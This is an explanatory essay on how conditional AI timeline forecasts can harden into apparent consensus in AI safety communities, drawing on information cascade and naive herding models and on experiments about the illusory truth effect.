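# Repetition, illusory truth and information cascades in AI safety communities

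## How a conditional claim could turn into a consensus forecast

An AI timeline is a person's or group's probability distribution over when AI will reach a defined level, often artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, uses that term to mean a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Other forecasters have in mind AI that could do any remote job, or AI that doubles the pace of science. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm, use timelines to decide whether to start a doctorate, found an organisation or fund a project that needs ten years to produce results.

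Much of the discussion takes place in a few public venues, including LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI, and the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The main philanthropic funders of AI safety include Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Some of the same people post on the forums, speak at effective altruism conferences, and apply for or assess grants from these funders.

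One worry is that people drop the conditions from a claim as they repeat it, until one author's view looks like the common finding of many. Suppose a researcher writes on LessWrong that AGI could arrive by 2030 if scaling (training AI systems with ever more computing power and data) continues. A few months later, a conference speaker who is short of time tells the audience that AGI could arrive by 2030, according to people who have studied the trends. Someone in the audience applies for a grant and justifies a three-year plan by saying that AGI is likely by 2030. The funder agrees and repeats the point in its published rationale. A student who has read the post, watched the talk and looked up the grant then tells a friend that most people in the field expect AGI by 2030.

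In this example, a conditional claim came to look like a consensus forecast without anyone lying. The speaker left out the "if", the applicant changed "could" to "likely", and the student, who had seen the date three times, mistook one argument for three separate ones.

### Four kinds of claim that sound like forecasts

The researcher's sentence is a conditional forecast, which states what may happen if something else holds. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a real one in January 2026. If the exponential growth in AI's abilities continues, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, AI is bound to surpass people at practically every task within a few years. Amodei added that the continuation "is not certain", though a decade-long record supports it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted the sentence with both the "if" and the caveat. 80,000 Hours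 kept the "if" but replaced the caveat with an ellipsis. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* dropped the "if" too, and stated that AI will soon surpass humans "judging by current improvements". A claim can therefore lose its qualifiers one at a time, where a qualifier is any wording that limits the claim (a condition, a probability, a hedge, a definition).

Some authors make the condition obvious. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a September 2025 report by the research group Epoch AI, examines what follows if scaling persists to 2030. It argues separately that scaling probably will persist, so a reader can reject that argument and still accept the first. The second argument considers six ways scaling might fail to persist, including shortages of data, electricity and money.

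A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail so that people can think it through. The best-known example in this field is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2027 when the writing began and 2028 by publication. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept the earlier date because 2027 was still his modal year "and because it would be annoying to change". The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the date by which the probability reaches 50%. The median can be much later than the mode when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would exist by then. Several newspapers had implied that the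 group was confident about 2027, an interpretation the group rejected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

Forecasts stated as probabilities usually come with qualifications, which can be lost when people repeat them. The October 2026 version of the 80,000 Hours guide gives a 40% chance of AI with transformative effects within the next few years. The author says this figure assumes no major pause in AI development, is "very roughly" 40%, and can shift by 25 percentage points depending on the day. Someone who reports that 80,000 Hours expects transformative AI within a few years drops all three qualifications and turns a probability below one half into an expectation. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists fourteen common mistakes about timelines, two of which apply here: forecasting what "could"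 happen instead of what will, and keeping the point estimate while dropping the error bars. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from about three years to more than a hundred.

The fourth kind of claim is advice to act as if something were true, because action matters most in that case. "Plan for short timelines" is the standard example. Ord accepts part of the reasoning behind it, agreeing that work aimed at an early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, and that it targets the period when society is least prepared. Suppose somebody gives AGI by 2030 a probability of only 0.2 but thinks a year of work counts ten times as much if AGI comes that soon. The early case then contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of expected value and the late case 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so about 71% of the value lies in an outcome they think improbable. They can sensibly spend most of the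 week preparing for it. Anyone who infers their forecast from that behaviour, or from a grant rationale that gives the plan without the weighting, will get it badly wrong.

### What a dropped condition costs

The damage from losing an "if" depends on numbers that the repeated sentence usually lacks. Suppose the LessWrong author puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 0.6 if scaling continues and at 0.1 if it does not, and thinks it a coin-flip whether scaling will continue. The overall probability is the average of the two cases, each weighted by its own chance:

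P(AGI by 2030) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35

Somebody who hears "60% by 2030" without the condition therefore overestimates the author's forecast by 25 points, and wrongly concludes that the author thinks AGI is more likely than not by then. A project that pays off only if AGI has not arrived by 2030 keeps 65% of its value under the author's real forecast but 40% under the misheard one, a difference that could change a funder's decision.

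The error equals the chance that the condition fails multiplied by the difference the condition makes, here 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.25. If the author thought scaling 90% likely to continue, the overall figure would be 0.55 and the careless listener would be off by only five percentage points, so not every missing "if" should count as a distortion. Semafor's wording dropped a condition that Amodei evidently expects to hold, since his essay also gives powerful AI "a very strong chance" of arriving in the next few years. The omission matters much more to a reader who doubts that progress will continue, because it hides the one premise on which that reader and Amodei disagree.

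### Four links in the chain

Four things have to go wrong before the student says "most people in the field expect", and researchers can test each one separately.

For repetition to turn a conditional claim into a consensus forecast, it has to make people believe the claim more. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. To matter here, the effect would have to hold for uncertain statements about the future and for readers who debate probabilities as a hobby.

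For a conditional claim to become a consensus forecast, speakers have to leave out the qualifier or listeners have to forget it. People also have to drop qualifiers more often than they add them. If they did both equally often, the errors would roughly cancel and the community would not drift towards certainty.

For the claim to look like a consensus, people then have to count one source as many. The student mistakenly treated the post, the talk and the grant as three pieces of evidence when two of them derived from the other. This can happen even when the claim is repeated exactly. If ten people repeat "35%, very uncertain" from the same author, a listener may become far too sure that 35% is right.

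Finally, people have to report the borrowed belief as their own. This reinforces the previous step, because when someone states a borrowed date without saying where it came from, the next listener can count them as another forecaster. In the extreme case, the result is an information cascade, in which people rationally copy earlier choices regardless of their own information, so later people learn nothing new from their choices.

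Sam Clarke described the last two steps in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, an October 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Clarke (2022) suspected that few of the people who report timelines have worked out their own view, and that everyone therefore updates on everyone else when the knowledge really comes from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Clarke had no count to support this. Even if it is true, the first two steps may not occur, since people could defer heavily to ten careful forecasters and still repeat every condition faithfully.

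### One's own view and the adjusted view

Forum members distinguish between an independent impression, which is the view a person would hold from the arguments alone, and an all-things-considered view, which is the one they hold after adjusting for what others think. An independent impression can draw on other people's reasons if the person has weighed them, but not on the mere fact that others believe something. Someone might find the arguments for AGI by 2030 persuasive and put the chance at 50%, notice that several well-informed friends say 20%, and settle on 35%. The 35% is the better guide to a career decision. But if everyone in the group reports only adjusted figures, each figure already partly reflects everyone else's opinion, and a newcomer who averages them counts the same opinions several times.

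The idea is older than the current argument about timelines. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces it to a comment Rolf Nelson left on the blog Overcoming Bias before LessWrong existed. Nelson lamented that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before factoring in the opinions of others, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, proposed "independent impression". When Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk recommended in 2009 that people state their impressions and beliefs separately, the economist Robin Hanson liked the proposal but asked where to draw the line between them. He asked which category covers something a person has just looked up in an encyclopedia, or dimly remembers looking up years ago.

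Hanson's difficulty is serious for AI timelines, because almost nobody has personally checked all the evidence. Deference here means adopting a belief because someone else holds it, without judging the reasons oneself. Clarke used the word more loosely, for treating another person's estimate as evidence, and a commenter on Clarke's post pointed out that the two are different. A person who is 95% sure of something and adopts an expert's 80% has deferred and become less confident, even though the expert thinks the claim is probably true. Another commenter, Emrik, doubted that people can tell when they are deferring. Someone who hears technical reasons why AI is a certain number of years away may feel persuaded by the reasons when they were actually persuaded by their trust in the speaker. If Emrik is right, asking people whether they formed their own view will undercount deference, even if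 they answer honestly.

### The rival explanation

People could also agree because they had seen the same evidence, in which case none of these mechanisms would be needed to explain the agreement. Shared evidence means public facts, such as new AI results, that move many people's beliefs in the same direction without any of them copying another, and there has been plenty of it. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the length of software task the best AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate doubled every seven months until mid-2024, and has doubled every four months since. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and thought they needed another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he reversed that judgement, and tens of thousands of other programmers were saying similar things. In October 2026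 AI solved hundreds of important mathematical problems. These developments gave even people who had never read LessWrong good reason to shorten their timelines.

On this account, the student's sentence could even be true. Most people in the field might expect AGI soon because each looked at the results and drew the natural conclusion.

Shared evidence and copying can both produce agreement, so agreement alone doesn't show which one caused it. If shared evidence caused it, forecasts should shift soon after important results, in both directions, and among people who do not read one another. Forecasters should also be able to name the result that changed their minds. If copying caused it, forecasts should cluster among friends and colleagues, people should give the same date for different definitions of AGI, and they should keep using a forecast after the person who made it has abandoned it.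 Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2027 at the start of 2025 to the end of 2030 a year later. If others copied his first figure, we would expect them to update later than he did.

Real forecasts probably change through a mix of shared evidence and social influence. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved to a median of about 2050 in July 2022 after underestimating how fast AI would improve on two standard tests, a clear response to shared evidence. In mid-2024, Lifland's median moved from 2038 to 2035. Lifland no longer remembers exactly why, but AI Futures Project reports Lifland's guess that it was at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. Even this influence is ambiguous, because those people may have shared good arguments as well as their dates.

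Selection can also make a community look unanimous, because doubters may never join, even if its members have neither copied one another nor seen new evidence. In 2021 Lifland discounted the views of people in AI safety, reasoning that the field attracts those who already expect AI soon. To distinguish selection from copying and new evidence, researchers have to follow the same people over time or compare them with informed outsiders.

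## Models of information cascades and naive herding

Economists have modelled how copying can make a group agree, even on something false. The standard model, from 1992, assumes that everyone reasons perfectly. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) changes one assumption by having people overlook that others are copying too. A crowd can form in either model, but its members become certain in Eyster and Rabin's model, whereas they know they might well be wrong in the standard one.

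### How perfect reasoners come to copy

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modelled people deciding in turn whether to adopt a behaviour. Suppose the behaviour is leaving a doctorate for a project that is worthwhile only if AGI comes soon. The world is in one of two states, "soon" or "late", which are equally likely at the start. Everyone has one private signal, a piece of evidence nobody else sees, which points to the true state with probability p. The signals are independent, so one person's misleading evidence does not make anyone else's more likely to mislead. People can see what everyone before them chose, but not the signals behind those choices. They gain only by choosing correctly, and they toss a coin if the options look equally good.

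Let p be 0.7. Ann chooses first and follows her signal. If she adopts, Bob can infer that her signal was favourable. If his own signal is also favourable, he adopts too. If it is not, the two signals cancel, so he puts the chance of "soon" at 50% and tosses the coin.

Carol comes third and sees two adoptions. She cannot tell whether Bob had a favourable signal or only tossed a coin, so she has to allow for both:

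P(two adoptions if AGI comes soon) = 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595

P(two adoptions if AGI comes late) = 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195

Two adoptions are about three times as likely if AGI is coming soon as if it is not, which by itself would lead Carol to put the probability that it is coming soon at 75%. A contrary signal of her own lowers this to 57%, which is still more than half, so she adopts. A favourable signal would raise it to 88%, and she would also adopt. After two adoptions, a third person with a contrary signal always arrives at a probability of (1 + p)/3, which is above one half whenever the signals are informative, so Carol adopts whichever signal she receives.

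Dan, who comes fourth, learns nothing from Carol's choice, because she would have adopted whatever her signal. He is in the same position as she was, so he adopts too, as does everyone after him. They are in an information cascade. If Ann and Bob choose differently, their signals cancel and Carol decides as though she were first. At p = 0.7 this happens to 21% of pairs, so the chance that four people choose without starting a cascade is 0.21 × 0.21, or about 4%.

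The crowd can also settle on the wrong choice. In each pair, both people choose correctly with probability 0.595 and both choose wrongly with probability 0.195, and after a split the next pair faces the same odds again. The chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is therefore 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%. For any p, the formula is:

P(wrong cascade) = (1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

Ann, deciding alone, is wrong 30% of the time. The thousandth person can learn from 999 earlier choices and is still wrong 25% of the time. If people revealed their signals instead, a group of eleven that followed the majority signal would be wrong only 8% of the time, and a large group would almost never be wrong. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch later reviewed thirty years of work on such models with Omer Tamuz in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2024). In a May 2021 draft, they calculate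 that people who see only choices get less than half the improvement they would get from seeing signals, whatever the value of p.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently developed the same idea and gave a starker example. A hundred people choose in turn between two restaurants, and all begin with the belief that A is 51% likely to be the better one. Ninety-nine of them have signals in favour of B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so she sensibly goes by the 51% and picks A. She would have picked A whatever her signal was, so her choice reveals nothing about it to the people after her. They reason the same way and also pick A, although the group's combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own signal, the third person and everyone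 after would have chosen B.

The 25% figure depends on how often people stick to their own signals in this way. In a June 2021 revision of the review, Bikhchandani and his co-authors assume that undecided people follow their own signal instead of tossing a coin. Bob's choice then always reveals his signal. Carol's 57% becomes 70%, and the share of wrong cascades falls from 25% to about 16%.

### Why cascades break easily

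A rational observer puts the chance of "soon" at 75% after two adoptions, and still at 75% after two thousand. Suppose a public report then favours "late", and such reports are right only 60% of the time, which makes the report weaker evidence than any one person's private signal. The next person with a contrary signal now puts the chance of "soon" at 47% instead of 57%, and rejects it. People then use their own signals again until a new cascade forms. The two thousand earlier adoptions do not prevent this, because nearly all of those adopters were copying.

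Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish cascades from other causes of conformity, such as groups punishing deviants, choices becoming more beneficial when others make them too, and people liking to fit in. Those pressures grow as more people conform, whereas a cascade is no stronger after a million adopters than after two. A researcher who adopts a funder's AI timeline in the hope of a grant is therefore not in a cascade, and a slightly disappointing AI result is unlikely to change the timeline in their next application.

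Bikhchandani and colleagues also calculated how much public evidence helps. With p = 0.75 and no public evidence, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if an average of one extra signal becomes public along the way, and to 98% with ten. Far more than ten new AI models and test results appear during the life of a forecast, so a cascade of rational people on a badly wrong timeline would be hard to sustain. This counts against cascades as an explanation for beliefs that have lasted through years of public results.

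Cascades can also break when the better option hasn't changed. In an example from the review's 2021 draft, people suspect that the better option may have changed after the hundredth choice. The probability that it has changed is 5%, but the crowd reverses its behaviour with a probability of more than 9%. A community could therefore swing between fashionable plans more often than the facts justify, even if its members made no mistakes in reasoning.

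A slightly better-informed leader makes the crowd less accurate. If Ann's signal is 71% accurate and everyone else's is 70% accurate, Bob and all the others follow her even when their own signals disagree. The crowd then relies on Ann's evidence alone and is right 71% of the time, compared with 75% if her signal were also 70% accurate. The draft mentions an old remedy from the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where the junior judges voted before their seniors. A grant committee can also have its junior members vote first.

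People in a cascade should also be aware of how little they know. Eyster and Rabin prove that someone who reasons correctly about two equally likely states has at most a 0.01/0.99 probability, or about 1%, of becoming at least 99% sure of the false one, regardless of what they have seen or whom they have copied. Rational people can often be wrong, as in the 25% of cascades that settle on the wrong choice, but only if they are unsure. A community that was often confident and wrong would have to be reasoning incorrectly.

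### Decisions can cascade where probabilities do not

So far, people have seen only each other's yes-or-no choices. On a forum they often see probabilities, which removes the reason for the cascade. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each state a probability that AGI is coming soon, again with p = 0.7. Ann has a favourable signal and says 70%. Bob also has one and says 84%. Carol has a contrary signal, so she says 70%. Dan can work out Carol's signal because the figure fell by exactly as much as one contrary signal would lower it. Everyone's evidence stays visible in this way, and as more people speak, the figure approaches 0% or 100%, whichever is right.

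The arithmetic is easier in log odds. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale, so each person's stated figure is the previous figure plus their own signal:

log odds of new statement = log odds of previous statement + log odds from own signal

Dan therefore needs only Carol's number, which already includes Ann's and Bob's evidence. If he added their numbers to it, he would count that evidence again.

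This works only if people state their beliefs finely enough. The review's 2021 draft includes a case with p = 0.7 in which people can answer only 0, ½ or 1, and lose points according to the square of their error. Ann's expected loss is 0.30 if she follows her signal and says 0 or 1, but 0.25 if she says ½. So she says ½ whatever her signal, nobody learns anything from her answer, and everyone else says ½ too. With five possible answers, the crowd's typical error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. If the signals are very weak, even 49 evenly spaced answers are too few. When p = 0.51, Ann is 51% sure, but the answers are about two percentage points apart, so she rounds to 50% and again hides her signal.

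Forum members round much more coarsely than that. Someone whose private evidence moves them from 50% to 53%, and who writes "about 50%", has told readers nothing about that evidence. A forecast can also become coarser as people repeat it. Once "35% by 2030" has turned into "AGI by 2030", others can only agree or disagree with it, which restores the conditions for a cascade. Dropping a qualifier therefore changes the claim's meaning and also hides how strongly each later speaker believes it.

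Banerjee's model is an exception to the rule about fine-grained answers. People can choose any point on a line but still herd, because only the exact right point earns a reward. Someone who moves even slightly away from an earlier person's choice gets nothing if that choice was correct. A forecast that misses the arrival of AGI by a year is usually still worth something, so the exception is a poor fit for timelines.

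Grant and career decisions are much closer to the original model. A funder may approve a project with 55% or 95% confidence, and outsiders see the same approval. Ten grants for work on short timelines could therefore rest on the evidence of the first two funders, even while the probabilities on a forum reflect everyone's evidence. A funder can prevent this by publishing its probability and its independent reasons, so that others see its signal as well as its decision.

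Very strong private evidence can also correct a group's mistake. According to the 2021 draft, Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved that a crowd eventually settles on the truth if private signals can be arbitrarily strong. Someone eventually sees evidence good enough to go against the crowd, and later people infer that this person had strong evidence. A researcher at an AI company who has watched an unreleased system solve a hard problem might have evidence of this kind. The researcher's dissent would not correct the group if others attributed it to temperament.

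### Naive herding

Careful forecasters who publish probabilities should therefore be safe from cascades, but Eyster and Rabin show that they can still make a different mistake. In their model, people treat each earlier statement as if it reflected only the speaker's own evidence. They do this because they fail to consider where others' opinions came from, not because they think others ignore one another.

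Let x₁ be the log odds from the first person's signal, x₂ the log odds from the second person's, and so on. Naive people add up all the statements they have seen, plus their own signal:

First person: x₁

Second person: x₁ + x₂

Third person: x₁ + (x₁ + x₂) + x₃ = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃

Fourth person: x₁ + (x₁ + x₂) + (2x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + x₄ = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄

The second person makes no mistake, because Ann had only her own evidence. The third counts the first signal twice, once in the first statement and once in the second. The fourth counts it four times, and the count doubles with each later person, so from the second person on, person k counts the first signal 2^(k−2) times. (Eyster and Rabin's introduction has k − 1 in the exponent, one more than their derivation gives.) The tenth person counts the first signal 256 times and their own once. The tenth person's weights on all ten signals add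 up to 512, so half of that person's opinion comes from the first person's evidence.

Suppose evidence can have any strength. The first two people happen to have evidence that would by itself justify a probability of 70%, and the next three have evidence that would by itself justify 30%. The table compares the probabilities they state.

| Person | Own evidence alone | Stated if everyone is rational | Stated if everyone is naive |
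|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | 30% | 70% | 84% |
| 4 | 30% | 50% | 97% |
| 5 | 30% | 30% | 99.9% |

Most of the evidence is against the claim, and five rational people would end at 30%. The naive group is almost certain that the claim is true, and each speaker after the third has raised the figure despite having evidence against the claim. Even a single early signal can cause lasting error. If the first person's evidence justifies 70% and everyone else's justifies 30%, each later naive person says 50%, however long the line, while the tenth rational person would say 0.1%.

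In Eyster and Rabin's main simulation, signals range from nearly worthless to nearly conclusive, and rational people always find the truth in the end. Among naive people, 11% of herds end up fully confident and wrong. By the tenth person, 11% of naive speakers already give the true state a probability of 5% or less, compared with 0.2% of rational ones. The 11% depends on the signals chosen for the simulation and is not an estimate for any real community. Eyster and Rabin say it is easy to construct cases in which the figure is 49%.

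Naive herders can even do worse than if they had heard from nobody. Suppose the penalty for a wrong forecast rises with the fourth power of the error. Someone who ignores all evidence and says 50% receives a penalty of 1/16 each time. Naive herders receive an average penalty of about 1/9, because the few who are certain and wrong are penalized so heavily. Rational people are never worse off on average for seeing what others think.

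Yes-or-no choices lead to the same overconfidence. Suppose each private signal is correct with probability p = 0.7, and someone with a contrary signal sees nine people adopt. A naive reader counts nine favourable signals against one and becomes 99.9% confident that adopting is right. A rational reader knows that seven of the nine were copying and is only 57% confident. Both adopt, so an observer who records only their choices cannot tell them apart. If a contrary report with 60% accuracy then comes out, the rational reader falls to 47% and rejects, while the naive reader falls only to 99.8% and still adopts.

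Naive people double-count evidence only when they can see several earlier opinions, as in a long forum thread. If each person hears only the previous speaker, naive people behave just like rational ones, because every signal reaches them exactly once. A rumour passed along such a chain may lose its wording, but nobody counts it twice. Repeated conversation does not prevent double counting. Eyster and Rabin consider three naive people who speak in turn forever and receive new evidence each time. Any one of them could learn the truth by ignoring the other two, yet all three can become certain of something false.

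The custom of stating an independent impression would remove the problem if everyone on the forum followed it. Each person would report what they believed before hearing from others, so the naive reader's assumption would be true, and adding up the statements would give the right answer. If everyone instead reported an all-things-considered view, a reader could rely on the latest one. A thread that mixes the two without labels is harder, because even a careful reader does not know which figures to add.

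Eyster and Rabin describe total naivety as an unrealistic simplification. Laboratory subjects often copy less than they should, giving too much weight to their own signals. But people who underrate others' opinions in general can still give the earliest ones too much weight compared with later ones, and that imbalance leads naive herds astray. Even when a group includes some rational people, who work out the truth, its naive members can still become confident and wrong.

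### Repetition and connections

*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models a broader error called persuasion bias, in which people fail to allow for the possibility that they are hearing repeated information. A person's influence on the group then depends on their connections as well as their accuracy, because a well-connected person's opinion reaches the same listener by several routes and the listener counts it each time. In the model, opinions on many separate issues also settle along a single left-right line. If people in AI safety had this bias, someone's AI timeline might predict their views on regulation or research strategy, even where no argument links them.

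The student who mistook one argument for three made an error of this kind. Naive herding is a narrower error that involves different people who each add something of their own, and it does not apply to evidence that the reader knows everyone has seen. Eyster and Rabin point out that naive people who have seen a public signal do not become surer when others act on it, because they understand that the others have no further information. Ten posts about one famous benchmark result would not mislead such a reader, but they could mislead someone with persuasion bias, who finds a claim more convincing each time it comes up.

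### What the models leave out

People in these models know exactly what earlier people chose or said, and the claims they pass on have no conditions to lose. The models therefore give no reason to expect that conditions will disappear, but they do suggest that losing one early would do the most harm. If naive readers give the first statement half the total weight, a forecast that loses its condition at the start will distort everything that follows, and a correction posted after ten replies will have little effect.

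The models also assume that people's evidence is independent, whereas much of the evidence about AI is public. Suppose ten people read the same report, which is right 70% of the time, and each says, without copying anyone, that its conclusion is 70% likely to be true. Someone who knows they all relied on the report should also say 70%, but someone who mistakes the ten statements for independent findings will reach 99.98%. So even if people agree about timelines only because they share evidence, people can still read too much into the agreement.

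In the binary model everyone gains equally from a correct choice, so a person who adopts an option always thinks it more likely than not to be correct. Decisions about short timelines are different, because people can sensibly prepare for advanced AI to arrive early even if they think that unlikely. A colleague who infers from such a decision that the person has evidence for short timelines will be mistaken before any copying begins.

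The models also fix the order in which people speak, while forum members choose when to post. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that the best-informed people tend to go first, because they have the least to gain by waiting. This would make leader-driven cascades more common than they would be if the order were random.

### How to tell a cascade from naive herding

Agreement on its own fits both models. They differ in how confident people are and in what happens when new evidence arrives.

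| What to measure | Rational cascade | Naive herding |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence as more people agree | Levels off after the first few | Keeps rising towards certainty |
| Reaction to weak contrary evidence | Many people may switch | Few people change their minds |
| Probabilities behind identical decisions | Vary with each person's own evidence | Bunch together near 0% or 100% |
| Direction of the next revision | Cannot be predicted from the current figure | Usually away from 50% |
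| Accuracy of confident forecasts | Matches the stated confidence | Falls well short of it |

To check these signs, researchers would have to ask people who made grants or changed careers for their probabilities, and ask again after more colleagues had made the same choice. A list of the grants or career moves would not be enough. It would be best to do this in a period without major AI results, since a strong new result can also raise everyone's confidence at once.

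A sudden change of plans after weak contrary evidence, such as a minor disappointment, would be hard to explain by naive herding. A lack of reaction is harder to interpret, because people may be herding naively, have good private evidence, or be protecting their standing with a funder.

Forecasts that keep moving in the same direction are also ambiguous evidence of herding. Naive herders' beliefs drift because each new speaker counts the old evidence again, but forecasters who respond too cautiously to a series of real advances will also drift, without copying anyone. A researcher could separate the two by comparing forecasters who read one another with equally informed people who do not. If herding is the cause, only the first group should keep moving when there is no news.

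A steady forecast can also be a sign of error. Eyster and Rabin prove that if a long line of naive people all stay between, say, 90% and 99% sure of something, it is more likely to be false than true. Double counting should have made them certain, so later evidence must have counted against the belief. In a rational group, the same steadiness would not suggest a mistake.

Accuracy would be the most decisive measure, but AGI will arrive at most once, and one event is not enough to calculate a hit rate. Researchers could score the same people on many smaller questions that are answered sooner, such as test results or release dates. If forecasts made with 95% confidence came true only 70% of the time, naive herding could explain the gap but rational cascades could not. Ordinary overconfidence in one's own judgement could also explain it, and would appear even among people who had never seen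 each other's forecasts.

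## Experiments on repetition and perceived truth

Since 1977, psychologists have tested, mostly with trivia, whether repetition alone makes a claim more convincing, as the model of persuasion bias assumes. On average it does, but the increase is small and shrinks over the following weeks. It also nearly disappears, at least for a day or two, among people who judged whether the claim was true when they first read it.

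### The standard experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate their confidence that each of 60 statements was true or false. The statements covered politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, and were plausible but obscure enough that few college students would know the answers. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, give two examples: lithium is the lightest of all metals (true), and the capybara is the largest of the marsupials (false). The participants attended three sessions, each two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others in only one. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of the others did not change.

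Most later experiments have two phases. In the exposure phase, participants read a set of statements while doing something else, such as rating how interesting each one is. In the test phase, which may follow immediately or weeks later, they rate the truth of a longer list that mixes those statements with new ones. The illusory truth effect is the average rating of the repeated statements minus the average rating of the new ones. Researchers usually rotate the statements so that each one is new to some participants and repeated for others. This rules out the possibility that the repeated statements were rated higher because they were more plausible to begin with.

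### Two explanations

The most common explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which someone reads or understands a statement. In daily life, true statements are often easier to process than false ones, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth too. Hassan and Barber cite supporting experiments in which people rated unrepeated statements as truer when the font was more legible or the speech was easier to understand. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) report in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* that researchers have reversed the effect by leading participants to associate ease with falsehood.

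People seem to notice that a statement is easy to process mainly when they can compare it with harder ones. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (Lesche and Stump, 2026) cites work by Dechêne and colleagues in which the truth effect appeared reliably only when people judged easy and difficult statements together.

The referential theory, which Unkelbach and Rom proposed in 2017, holds that a statement seems truer when its words call up more memories and those memories fit together. Someone who reads "AGI will arrive by 2030" already has memories connected with AGI and with the year 2030. Reading the sentence links them, and reading it again strengthens the link. A well-connected statement is also easier to process, so both theories can be right.

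The fluency and referential theories lead to different predictions when two sentences share words but conflict in meaning. After someone reads "AGI will arrive by 2030", the sentence "AGI will not arrive by 2030" should be easier to read because most of its words are familiar, so under the fluency theory it should seem more credible. Under the referential theory it should gain no credibility, because it connects those words in an incompatible way. If the referential theory is right, a date should seem less credible on a forum where people argue over it than on one where people only repeat it, even if both forums mention it equally often.

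### How large the effect is

Ye and colleagues combined 366 measurements of the effect from 182 studies, dated 1977 to 2025, with 31,184 participants. They expressed the effect as g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. After correcting for this, they estimated an average effect of 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.37 means that the average rating for repeated statements is higher than about 64% of the ratings for new ones.

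The effect varies widely between settings. The variances that Ye and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, repetition would do nothing or lower truth ratings in about one setting in five. Part of this spread comes from experiments that told participants which statements were false, and part may be an artefact of how researchers standardise their results. Even so, the average may not apply to a particular forum.

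Several of the comparisons bear directly on how people read about AI:

| Condition | Effect (g) | 95% interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged truth at first reading | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| Did an unrelated task at first reading | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| Only read or listened | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| Ordinary statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
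| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 12 |
| Repeated word for word | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 350 |
| Repeated in other words | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 | 16 |
| Same people rated new and repeated statements | 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 361 |
| Separate groups rated new and repeated statements | 0.17 | −0.28 to 0.61 | 5 |

The figure of 0.10 is the most encouraging for a community that likes to argue. People who judged each statement's truth at first reading may have recalled what they knew about it, and so relied less on how easy it was to process later. But in the experiments that Ye and colleagues cite on this point, the protection wore off after about two days.

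Headlines may produce a smaller effect because many of these studies used items from social media without checking that readers would find them ambiguous. Readers may also be warier of anything that looks like a social media post.

Paraphrases raise perceived truth at least as much as exact repetition. The estimated effect is 0.63 for paraphrases and 0.36 for exact repetition, but the paraphrase estimate rests on only 16 effects and the difference is not significant, so these results don't show that rewording a claim makes it more persuasive. They suggest that a blog post, a talk and a grant rationale can reinforce one another even if they word a claim differently, provided they keep its core meaning. Whether a conditional claim keeps its core meaning when the "if" is dropped is a separate question.

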